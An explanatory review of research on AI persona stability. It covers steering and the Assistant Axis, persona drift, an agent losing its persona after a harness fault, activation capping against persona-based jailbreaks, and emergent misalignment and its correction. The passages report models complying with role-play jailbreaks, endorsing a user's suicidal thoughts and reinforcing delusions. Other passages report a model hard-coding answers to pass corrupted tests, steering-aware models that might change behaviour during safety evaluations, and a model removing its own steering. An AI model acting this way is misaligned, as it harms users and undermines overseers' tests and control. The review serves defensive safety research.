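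Steering can also affect a model that doesn't report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read from its activations where the answer formed. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, asking about the state produced almost no more reports than matched controls did, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

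Researchers could test whether a model deliberately defends its identity by steering it toward a false name, asking whether it detects any interference, and then asking again who it is while the steering continues. If noticing helps, models that report the steering should recover their trained name more often than equally steered models that don't.

For now, detection is mainly useful for telling people about the steering. A model trained to detect steering could alert its developer to tampering, at least when the vectors resemble those in its training. But the same ability could make safety evaluations less reliable. Researchers sometimes steer a model to see how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model that detects the steering could change its behaviour.

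## Returning to the default identity when an assigned persona loses its support

Most of the experiments in this section use a prompt or a conversation, rather than a vector added to the activations, to move the model away from its default character. Researchers then observe whether the model returns to that character when the influence weakens. These experiments are a useful comparison for steering because a persona that comes from text can fade or disappear while the conversation continues.

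### Drift over a conversation

Lu and colleagues tested how far ordinary conversation moves a model. They used the same three models as in their steering experiments, this time with no system prompt, and had three others (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each simulated user held 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, personal problems people might take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. The researchers then measured where each reply fell on the Assistant Axis.

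The models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, drifting only slightly. In therapy-like conversations and those about AI consciousness, they moved steadily away from it. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The most assistant-like replies came after users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. The least assistant-like came after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its experience. In one conversation about consciousness, Qwen first hedged about whether it was aware. The user kept pushing and mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Qwen still described itself as an AI, so its judgement seems to have changed more than its self-description.

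The latest user message predicts a reply's position on the axis much better than it predicts the change from the previous reply. These sound like two separate findings, but the second largely follows from the first. Suppose that position p depends only on the latest message m, plus noise e:

p_t = f(m_t) + e_t

p_t − p_(t−1) = f(m_t) − f(m_(t−1)) + e_t − e_(t−1)

The change also depends on the previous message, which the prediction leaves out. If the R² for position is 0.65 and the effects of neighbouring messages correlate at 0.5, the R² for the change is about 0.12, close to the measured 0.10.

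The data fit a model with almost no memory of its earlier position. They don't prove that it has none, because the last message is usually related to the earlier conversation. Someone who writes about grief at turn ten was probably writing about grief at turn three. Keeping the history fixed and changing only the last message would separate the effect of that message from the effect of the earlier conversation.

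### The information broker

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes closer to that test, because the topic changes while the original role instruction stays in the context. The first message assigned Qwen 3 32B the role of an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Qwen complied with requests for unethical information, and its position on the axis dropped. It dropped again when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent. Its position rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research.

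After several such explanations, Qwen had returned to the assistant's usual range. The user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", a state that the model tends to return to.

Qwen clearly moved back along the axis in this conversation, but its refusals are harder to interpret. The passport request differed from the earlier ones, and the published account doesn't include a run in which the user made it at the start, so Qwen might have refused it half the time anyway. Half the samples still complied, which shows that a model can return to the assistant's position on the axis without always regaining its refusals.

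### Habits that carry over between turns

In other experiments, a model's earlier behavior persists more. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked a model a series of related questions in one conversation and recorded whether it refused each one. On one set of harmful requests, averaged over three open-weight models, the probability of refusing was 0.90 if the model had just refused and 0.33 if it had just answered.

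If each turn depends only on the one before, the gap between these two probabilities shows how long the influence lasts:

gap after t turns = (0.90 − 0.33)^t = 0.57^t

It shrinks from 57 percentage points after one turn to about 6 after five. Sycophancy and hallucination carried over less than refusal did.

Some of this inertia may come from the questions themselves, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar ones next to each other, and a model would often treat similar questions the same way even in separate conversations. When they shuffled the topics, the carry-over weakened. This is consistent with the broker case, where the user moved from illicit requests to ordinary questions about investing. A change of subject seems to help a model leave a recent pattern of behaviour, good or bad.

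Instructions given only at the start of a conversation tend to lose their effect as well. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models drifted from an assigned role within eight rounds and eventually returned to their default style of response. One proposed cause is that the model's attention to the opening instructions weakens as the conversation gets longer.

*DIAL* (2026) compares this fading with continuous steering over ten turns. When a concept appeared only in the first turn, its score fell to 0.14 or 0.20 by the tenth, depending on the method, compared with 0.16 for a model given no instruction. Steering every token preserved the concept better, but its effect also weakened over the conversation. Unlike a steering vector, which stays at full strength until someone switches it off, a prompted persona can therefore lose its support without anyone removing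 it.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

In a cleaner case, a software fault removed the persona's instructions all at once. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, an always-on personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Scheduled messages called heartbeats prompted Paul to check whether anything needed doing. When its user greeted it on Discord one day in February 2026, the agent replied as though Paul were someone else and said that it had no direct access to Discord.

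Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually caused the model to lose the persona. He recreated the situation with the persona prompt in place, and replayed the original conversation word for word, but saw no failures in 46 tests.

The real cause was in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and messages. It added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 to 27,478 characters between the first and second turns. The conversation history was intact, including everything the agent had said as Paul.

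This let Fraile Navarro remove the persona prompt while keeping the history. In the main experiment, he sent between 1 and 15 heartbeats and then the user's original greeting. He counted a session as a failure if the agent leaked the heartbeat code into its reply, didn't recognise the channel, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Persona prompt | What came before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
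| First turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| First turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in references to the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Restored for the test message | Heartbeats without it | 0 of 10 failed |

The number of heartbeats made little difference, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed. The failures also mix loss of identity with loss of information about the chat channel, which was part of the missing text. An agent might fail to recognise Discord just because nobody had told it about the channel. The more relevant figure for identity is that 31 of the 40 agents treated Paul as someone else. Restoring the persona without the explicit note about the channel still rescued all ten sessions, which suggests that the note was not the main support.

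The effect was reversible within a single conversation. In five out of five sessions, the agent referred to Paul in the third person while the persona prompt was missing and in the first person once the prompt was restored. Other operators of the same harness independently reported resumed sessions that behaved like generic Claude, so the fault was not limited to one agent.

### Represented and enacted identity

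In the original incident, the agent resumed normal conversation after the user contradicted it. When Fraile Navarro repeated this correction in the 37 failed sessions, 13 returned to normal conversation. In further sessions, he asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?" to test whether they had become Paul again. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona prompt.

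Fraile Navarro calls this a difference between a represented identity and an enacted one. An identity is represented if the model has information about it, here in the conversation history. The model enacts an identity when it speaks as that character and uses "I" to refer to it. The recovered agents could still read about Paul and behave suitably toward the user, but they now used "I" to refer to Claude.

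An observer could easily miss the change. In another variant, the greeting left out the name "Paul", and none of ten agents without the persona prompt treated Paul as a third party, but all ten identified as Claude when asked directly. The 20 successes after a rich human conversation likewise show only that the agents didn't visibly disown Paul. They might not have identified as Paul if asked directly.

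The gap between recovered agents and controls is very large under both schemes for classifying the replies, though the exact counts differ somewhat. Under the original scheme, 0 of 18 recovered agents and 15 of 17 controls identified as Paul. The coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, so Fraile Navarro introduced a second scheme based on which name held the first-person position.

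Every control that spoke as Paul also mentioned the underlying model, as in "Opus 4.5 under the hood", so the persona had not displaced the fact that Paul was a language model. Steered Qwen, by contrast, claimed to be a human named Alex Carter. The models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison, and Paul's prompt may have mentioned the model by name. Still, a prompted persona can evidently coexist with the trained self-description, whereas steering along the Assistant Axis can replace that description with a false one.

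Conversely, the assistant may remain represented while a model enacts another character. Danilov and colleagues found that features for the assistant's traits often stayed active while a model played someone else. They measured activations, whereas Fraile Navarro studied only behaviour. He shows that Paul remained in the text, and proposes looking inside the model as a next step.

### What the agents returned to

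The agents may have returned to the Claude identity because they were following the instructions that remained, rather than because of their training. The experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and this harness's own system prompt, more than 27,000 characters long, was present on every turn. Fraile Navarro himself describes the agents as reverting to the "harness identity".

Training probably contributed as well. By default, the model calls itself Claude and introduces itself as an AI assistant, and a prompt that fits this default should take effect more easily than one that opposes it. The results can't show how much training and the harness prompt each contributed. It would help to resume the session with an empty system prompt, and also with a harness prompt that names some other assistant. If agents with no prompt called themselves Claude, that would be good evidence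 for training. If agents with the altered prompt adopted the new name, that would mean the harness prompt's wording matters more than the current experiment can show.

Unlike the human conversation, the heartbeats are automatic and contain almost nothing about Paul. Fraile Navarro acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of these two differences. He also tested only one model in one software setup.

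Restoring a self-description doesn't always restore behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which an edit to an agent's self-description raised its score for the intended trait from 2.0 to 7.0. After the original description returned, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Paul's first-person identity changed almost as soon as the prompt did, but this agent kept about two thirds of its changed behaviour. The two results use different measures, and a name may be easier to switch than a way of working. An agent's accumulated text can also preserve habits after the description that started them is removed.

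### Is the assistant where models settle?

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The broker case fits this only loosely, because the user's how-to questions were the kind people ask an assistant. If a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message, such questions would move Qwen toward the assistant even with no internal pull toward that state. A better test would start from several personas, send each the same neutral messages, and see whether they converge.

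In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on social and policy questions, with no human user. They converted each response into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. Conversations from different models began close together and moved toward different regions. The same general pattern appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

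One of their measures divides the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own responses. All the models scored above 1, between 1.50 and 4.08, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation. This threshold is too easy to pass. With W for the spread of each group and D for the distance between their centres, the score is:

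(W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

Two groups with the same centre and spread would still score 2, so the repeated runs are better evidence of model-specific regions than the score is.

These regions are defined by text, and nobody has placed them on the Assistant Axis. Some look rather unlike an ordinary assistant. For example, Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's account of a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4. At least 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. The conversation partner also matters. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew others toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

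Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest in *Where is the Mind?* that personas may be stable regions of this kind within a model's activations. They count at least two that recur without explicit prompting, the helpful assistant and the "evil" persona that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour. If they are right, the assistant is one of several regions where a model can settle. The conversations so far suggest that models tend to settle there when someone asks for ordinary help, and that they may settle elsewhere when the conversation turns to the model itself or has no human in it.

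### When steering stops partway

The closest equivalent to removing Paul's prompt would be to steer a model into another character, turn off the steering vector during the conversation, and ask the model who it is. Existing experiments turn off the steering but measure behaviours other than the identity the model reports.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short run of tokens starting with the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after a long passage of reasoning, so the effects of brief steering can continue within a reply after the steering stops.

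How long an effect lasts depends on the behaviour. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered models through single neurons and then stopped the intervention. Steering one neuron made Llama-3.1-8B multiply where it should have added, and the effect remained afterwards in 8% to 33% of cases. Steering another made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese instead of English, which persisted in 83% to 100% of cases.

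The text already in the model's context explains the second result. When Liu gave the model an opening in Chinese and did not alter the neuron, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, but it never did so after an ordinary opening. A false name is probably more like the language switch than the arithmetic error, because a reply that begins as Alex Carter makes the model more likely to continue as him.

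Steering can also leave traces that don't appear in the text. As a model reads and writes, it stores vectors for each token in a cache and uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes these vectors once, after the model has read the prompt, and the change influences the tokens that follow. According to the project page *Improving Activation Steering*, ordinary steering leaves altered vectors in the cache, which makes the text less coherent over later turns.

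Whether those traces survive may depend on how a company runs its servers. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another machine, that machine commonly rebuilds the cache by rereading the transcript. If it does so without the steering vector, the altered cache entries disappear and only the steered text remains. A steered persona might then fade in one setup and persist in another, even if the text is identical. To separate the influence of the cache from that of the text, an identity test would need to try both setups and add a third condition that replaces the steered replies with ordinary ones.

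In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers gave OLMo-2-32B a tool called "reset_context" that removed any steering they had imposed. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong steering toward negative valence (roughly, a bad internal state) and on 21% under weaker negative steering. The rate was about 7% for steering in random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one transcript, the model called the tool in the same turn in which it said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

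The model was therefore selective about which steering it removed, which goes beyond reporting an injection. But it may not have been protecting its identity. A push toward negative states could make any action called "reset" more attractive, much as a person might restart a malfunctioning computer. And in that transcript, the model still described itself in the standard way, as an AI assistant, while the steering was on.

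## Using steering to hold or restore the assistant identity

Few models have a tool for removing steering, but developers can themselves steer a model back toward the assistant identity. Lu and colleagues tried this against jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. They sampled 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and harmful questions, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The questions alone drew harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. A judge model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 samples.

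Adding the Assistant Axis to the activations significantly reduced harmful answers, while refusals rose slightly in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B played an eco-extremist, steering changed its suggestions from vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses to boycotts and reports to regulators.

Anthropic warns that constant steering toward the assistant could hurt a model's capabilities. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers an explanation: a model's activations normally stay in or near a limited region of the activation space. Adding a fixed vector moves them in a straight line, and capability declines as they leave that region. Steering does little for a model that is already answering as the assistant, but it still reduces the model's capability.

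### Setting a minimum instead of pushing

Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. Despite the name, this cap sets a minimum.

If h = (2, 5), v = (1, 0) and the threshold τ is 4, then h·v − τ = 2 − 4 = −2. The smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the update adds 2v and gives (2, 5) + 2(1, 0) = (4, 5). For the activation (7, 5), h·v − τ = 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Adding 2v to both activations would instead give (4, 5) and (9, 5), moving the second one even though it was already above the threshold.

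Capping discards some information. An activation of (−3, 5) would also become (4, 5), so later layers could not recover from the first coordinate how far below the threshold the activation had been.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues looked at where 912,000 of their earlier responses, both role-played and default, fell on the axis. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harm with preserving capabilities. They add that the average default response lies near the 25th percentile. This makes more sense if the percentiles count down from the assistant end than if they count up from the role-playing end, because most of the responses were role-played and should fall farther from the assistant end than the average default response.

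If the threshold is close to the average default response, roughly half of ordinary assistant responses would fall below it, so capping would alter them, though often only a little. Anthropic calls capping a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour untouched. That may be true, but capping probably changes activations more often than it changes behaviour.

Lu and colleagues had to cap activations at several layers at once to get a useful effect, possibly because later layers partly undo a change made at a single layer, as they sometimes do with other helpful steering. They computed a separate axis for each layer and tried blocks of adjacent layers at different depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

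### Fewer harmful answers, with capabilities intact

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks and four capability benchmarks:

- IFEval, for following instructions (541 problems)
- MMLU Pro, for general knowledge (1,400 problems)
- GSM8K, for school mathematics (1,000 problems)
- EQ-Bench, for emotional intelligence (171 problems), which they included because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills"

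With the best settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% without a loss in benchmark performance, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. But Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

Even a 60% cut leaves many successful attacks. Applied to the unsteered range, it gives:

0.4 × 65.3% ≈ 26%

0.4 × 88.5% ≈ 35%

These rates are still far above the 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak, so capping reduces the effect of a harmful persona but doesn't return the model to its usual level of safety.

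The results are probably also a little optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that they report. They compared settings by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests steering by addition, with settings chosen on one set of data and applied to another. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945, but the effects on capabilities were less predictable. When the permitted capability loss was 1%, only 37.5% of the settings both kept their effect on behaviour and stayed within the limit. When it was 3%, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed the benchmarks still damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover.

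Writing fiction is an obvious ability to check under the Assistant cap, because requests for a particular literary voice move a model away from the assistant end of the axis, where the cap is likely to act. None of the four benchmarks measures the quality of creative writing or harmless role-play.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

With the cap on, Lu and colleagues also replayed the user messages from several earlier conversations. In the one about consciousness, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions and instead nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. In another, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and later expressed suicidal thoughts, which the uncapped model endorsed. The capped model recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to connect with other people.

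The cap had a different effect in the information-broker conversation, where Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives. Capping changed the model's compliance in this case more than the character it played.

These examples are encouraging, but there are only a few of them. The researchers chose conversations in which the uncapped model had behaved badly, so a second run might have gone somewhat better even without the cap. The later user messages were also replies to the uncapped model, although the researchers say this didn't greatly disrupt the conversations. They don't claim the capped answers were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

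Holding a model to its default persona helps only if that default is good. Anthropic distinguishes between constructing a persona and stabilising it, and capping only stabilises it. If a model flatters its users by default, a cap could keep it flattering them. And if harmful fine-tuning has changed the default, a cap calibrated on the fine-tuned model might preserve the damage.

### Thresholds in newer models

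Other researchers have since used thresholds along different directions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) applied capping to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a reasoning model, programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. Without intervention, it cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the uncorrupted originals.

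Their cap sets a maximum along a direction associated with cheating:

h → h − v·max(h·v − τ, 0)

This reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of original problems solved. It acted on the model's reasoning tokens at a single layer.

Meek and colleagues also tried a minimum, the operation Lu and colleagues use, but it tended to work less well. The comparison isn't direct, because their minimum applied to a direction for citing written rules against cheating, not to the Assistant Axis. Simply putting those rules in the prompt reduced cheating to 2%, although the researchers expect prompts to become less reliable over long contexts. The best result came from adding a vector trained for the purpose, which eliminated cheating in the test and raised the solve rate to 82%, so a threshold is not always better than constant addition.

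*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* makes a stronger case for thresholds. It compares three ways of restoring honesty or compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under a malicious system prompt. The first adds the same vector to every token. The second moves any token below a boundary to a fixed target. The third reflects such tokens across the boundary. If m is the boundary and p the token's component along the direction, full reflection gives:

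p → 2m − p, if p < m

The correction is large only for tokens whose component is far below m. With m = 4, a component of 2 becomes 6, but a component of 3.9 becomes only 4.1.

All three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion. Constant addition lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and produced the most repetitive text in long conversations. Reflection preserved capabilities best.

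The fixed-target method was nearly as good, except when it steered Llama toward honesty. Many neutral tokens in Llama fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method also altered text unrelated to dishonesty. The Assistant cap could have a similar problem if its threshold is close to the average default response, but it would move tokens just below the threshold much less than a distant target would.

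### Restoring refusal without removing the persona

Developers could instead strengthen refusal directly and leave the assigned character alone, but this can backfire. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), amplifying the refusal direction in Mistral-7B raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%. According to the paper, the model starts to refuse, but the persona in its context then leads it back toward the harmful content. This explains why the defence fails, but not why the attacks succeeded more often.

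Amplifying refusal while also ablating a persona direction worked much better, lowering attack success to 17.5% without adding refusals on a set of harmless but provocative requests. This supports the idea behind the Assistant cap, that a defence against persona jailbreaks should act on the character as well as on refusal.

Steering against a role-play can make a model refuse too much. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes edits to the activations at the start of the model's reply that counter the effect of the jailbreak's fictional scenario. On average, these edits reduced harmful compliance in all four models tested, but they also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A model that refuses nearly everything has not recovered its assistant identity, since the trained assistant is supposed to be helpful as well as safe.

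### Reactivating the assistant after bad training

Capping keeps a model near a default that still exists. Harmful fine-tuning, such as the narrow bad-advice training that causes emergent misalignment, changes the weights, so it could damage the default itself. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined what such training had switched off in GPT-4o.

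OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with about two million latents, trained on the base model's activations. The researchers selected the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after bad-advice training. They steered the misaligned models with each one separately, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation length.

The latent that had fallen most also worked best. Boosting it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other effective latents made the text less coherent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent, for several reasons:

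- In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message, and no other latent is more active there.
- It is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt.
- Among web documents, it responds most to instructional and explanatory text.
- Boosting it makes answers clear and practical, while suppressing it makes them abstract and whimsical.

The last contrast resembles the one between the two ends of the Assistant Axis, though OpenAI found the latent by a different method in a different model. Many of the other effective latents also relate to answering questions or giving advice.

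Suppressing these latents in the original model had a much weaker effect. Many of the latents that best corrected misaligned models did little to misalign the original. By contrast, boosting the latents for misaligned personas misaligned the original model, and suppressing them corrected the misaligned ones. OpenAI concludes that misaligned-persona latents drive bad behaviour, while assistant latents protect against it.

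A toy example shows how this asymmetry can arise. Suppose a language model behaves badly only when the strength of a harmful driver exceeds that of the model's protection by more than 2.

| | Driver | Protection | Difference | Misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 3 | −3 | No |
| Original, protection removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original, driver boosted | 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| After bad training | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
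| After bad training, protection restored | 4 | 3 | 1 | No |
| After bad training, driver removed | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |

Removing the protection has no effect when nothing is driving the behavior it protects against. This also fits the earlier finding that steering a model away from the assistant changes its claimed identity far more than its harmfulness.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security data and found a similar pattern. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The table shows the effect of boosting one weakened feature in each of three models trained on bad medical advice.

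| Model | Boosted feature | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety and consent warnings | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

Only the Llama feature is clearly about identity. At least on this test, boosting a habit of giving warnings or hedging politely can correct a misaligned model, as can reactivating the assistant's self-description.

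The test is small, with eight questions and 30 answers to each. Llama's misaligned answers fell from 55 to 4 out of 240. Vetter and colleagues also searched over steering strengths for good results, which makes low counts more likely. The corrections often carried over to the other training domains, but models trained on the security data were harder to correct.

### Erased or only suppressed?

One steering vector restored helpful, harmless behaviour after bad-advice training, so the training seems to have suppressed that behaviour without deleting it, at least in these experiments. The vector is the same list of numbers at every token, so it can't contain the knowledge needed to answer many different questions well. That knowledge must still be in the weights. Longer or more varied harmful training might do more permanent damage.

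It is less clear that steering restored the original assistant. OpenAI's latent comes from an autoencoder trained on the base model, and it activates strongly on instructional web pages. Boosting it might make the model write like a generic author of practical advice, and such a model would pass a test for misalignment without having the assistant's name, refusals or values. The latent is also active at the start of assistant messages, which suggests a closer link to the trained persona, but OpenAI doesn't report asking the corrected models who they were or measuring their refusals separately.

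Steering can also override a model's current state instead of restoring its earlier one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* compares honesty scores on the MASK benchmark in two cases, both using a steering vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B.

| | No steering | Fixed-target steering | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Model misaligned by risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

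The old vector still worked after the harmful training, so the honesty direction had survived. But the steered models scored nearly the same whether or not they had been misaligned, and both groups were far more honest than the original model without steering, so the vector did more than undo the damage. OpenAI's steering could have done something similar, since its strength was a fixed fraction of the activation length, regardless of how active the latent had originally been.

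OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. Prompted personas seem to work differently. Danilov and colleagues found that many of the assistant's features stayed active while a model played other characters. Suppression might occur only with fine-tuning, or only with personas that conflict with the assistant's values. Fine-tuning a model to be a harmless character, such as a cheerful pirate, would help distinguish these possibilities.

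Recovery isn't always as complete as in GPT-4o. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tests steering on misaligned agents that process both images and text. Their misalignment score was 50.36 after the most effective steering and 40.79 after a round of fine-tuning on benign examples. Neither method fully restored the agents' safety.

The misaligned persona can also survive correction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions in Qwen2.5-14B that produced broad misalignment when added to the model before any harmful fine-tuning, with up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Nadaf then tried three ways of editing these directions out of the weights after harmful training, and none removed the disposition. With the most precise edit, misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model.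 A model may therefore still be able to act as the misaligned persona after steering or weight editing has restored its assistant-like behaviour.

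## Training values and identity so that they survive intervention

Capping works only while someone applies it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the cap off or add a vector that pushes the activations the other way. For open-weight models, lasting protection would have to come from training.

### What persona selection implies about depth

Marks and colleagues call their account of post-training the persona selection model. It treats training as a way of weighing evidence. A pretrained network has learned a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example shows the Assistant giving a certain answer to a prompt. Hypotheses that predicted the answer gain weight, and the others lose it. For two candidate characters A and B:

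new odds of A over B = old odds × P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is nine times as likely to write insecure code. One insecure example cuts the odds to 11 to 1. If the examples count as independent evidence, a third makes malice more likely, at about 7 to 1. This also explains why the same code does little broad damage when the prompts explicitly ask for it. A well-meaning assistant would write it too, so each example barely changes the odds.

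On this account, no amount of post-training reduces the probability of a rejected character to zero. Text in the conversation can shift that probability again, for example when a prompt shows the Assistant complying with a long series of harmful requests. Post-training also has little to select from if few characters in the pretraining corpus have the right values, so Marks and colleagues want developers to add descriptions of admirable AIs to the training data.

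Refusal may be separate from the model's character. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training can also make "lightweight" changes, such as adding a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. If refusal works like such a filter, an edit could remove it and leave the character intact, which would fit the finding that OLMo-3's moral judgement stayed stable after ablation.

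One reader, commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues, objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed well-meaning would also have seemed to confirm the theory. In the example above, the conclusion depends entirely on the factor of nine, which nobody measured in advance. The example given in reply was a model trained to use archaic bird names, which then claimed that the United States has 38 states. The opposite result would be much harder for the theory to explain in that case, but the theory still has to be tested on predictions made before the results are known.

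One such prediction is that better characters in the pretraining text should produce a better assistant after the same post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. More positive text about AI made the models better aligned, and the improvement persisted through post-training.

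### Writing the assistant into pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further by adding passages in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining text. They started from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, harm, honesty and the use of power. A Qwen model then wrote a short first-person reflection on each of 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus, citing articles of the constitution where they applied. The reflections average 53 tokens, so they make up only about 0.55% of the training text.

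Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful and half from benign ones, so that the persona would not appear only next to harmful material. The classifier marked far too many documents as harmful. When a stronger model regraded 975 documents from the most severe class, it found 61% to be benign. These errors probably did little damage, because a mislabelled document just received a reflection on harmless text.

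Each reflection is inserted at a random point in its document, after a special marker that also opens the assistant's turns in post-training. The researchers blocked the rest of the document from attending to the reflection, so the network learns to continue an ordinary web page as if nothing had interrupted it. It separately learns what the assistant would think of that page.

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens:

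- a standard model, with no reflections
- a filtered model, which learned nothing from the documents marked as harmful
- an early model, with reflections throughout pretraining
- a late model, with reflections only in the final phase
- a model with both early and late reflections

The early and late models learned from the same reflections, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of timing. All five models then had identical post-training on 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of them about safety, with answers written in the persona's style. Post-training included no reinforcement learning.

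### What early reflections changed

The researchers tested values with two benchmarks. The first has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. Without seeing the constitution, the early model chose correctly 66.7% of the time and the standard model 55.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The second presents moral dilemmas for an AI, such as whether to report fabricated results in a drug trial or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. Its score is how often the model picks an option that involves deception, power-seeking or a similar risk.

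Minder and colleagues also ran the comparison on a smaller model. The table shows the early model's lead in percentage points.

| Early model's lead | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest constitution questions, over standard | about 6 | about 18 |
| Hardest constitution questions, over late | about 7 | about 14 |
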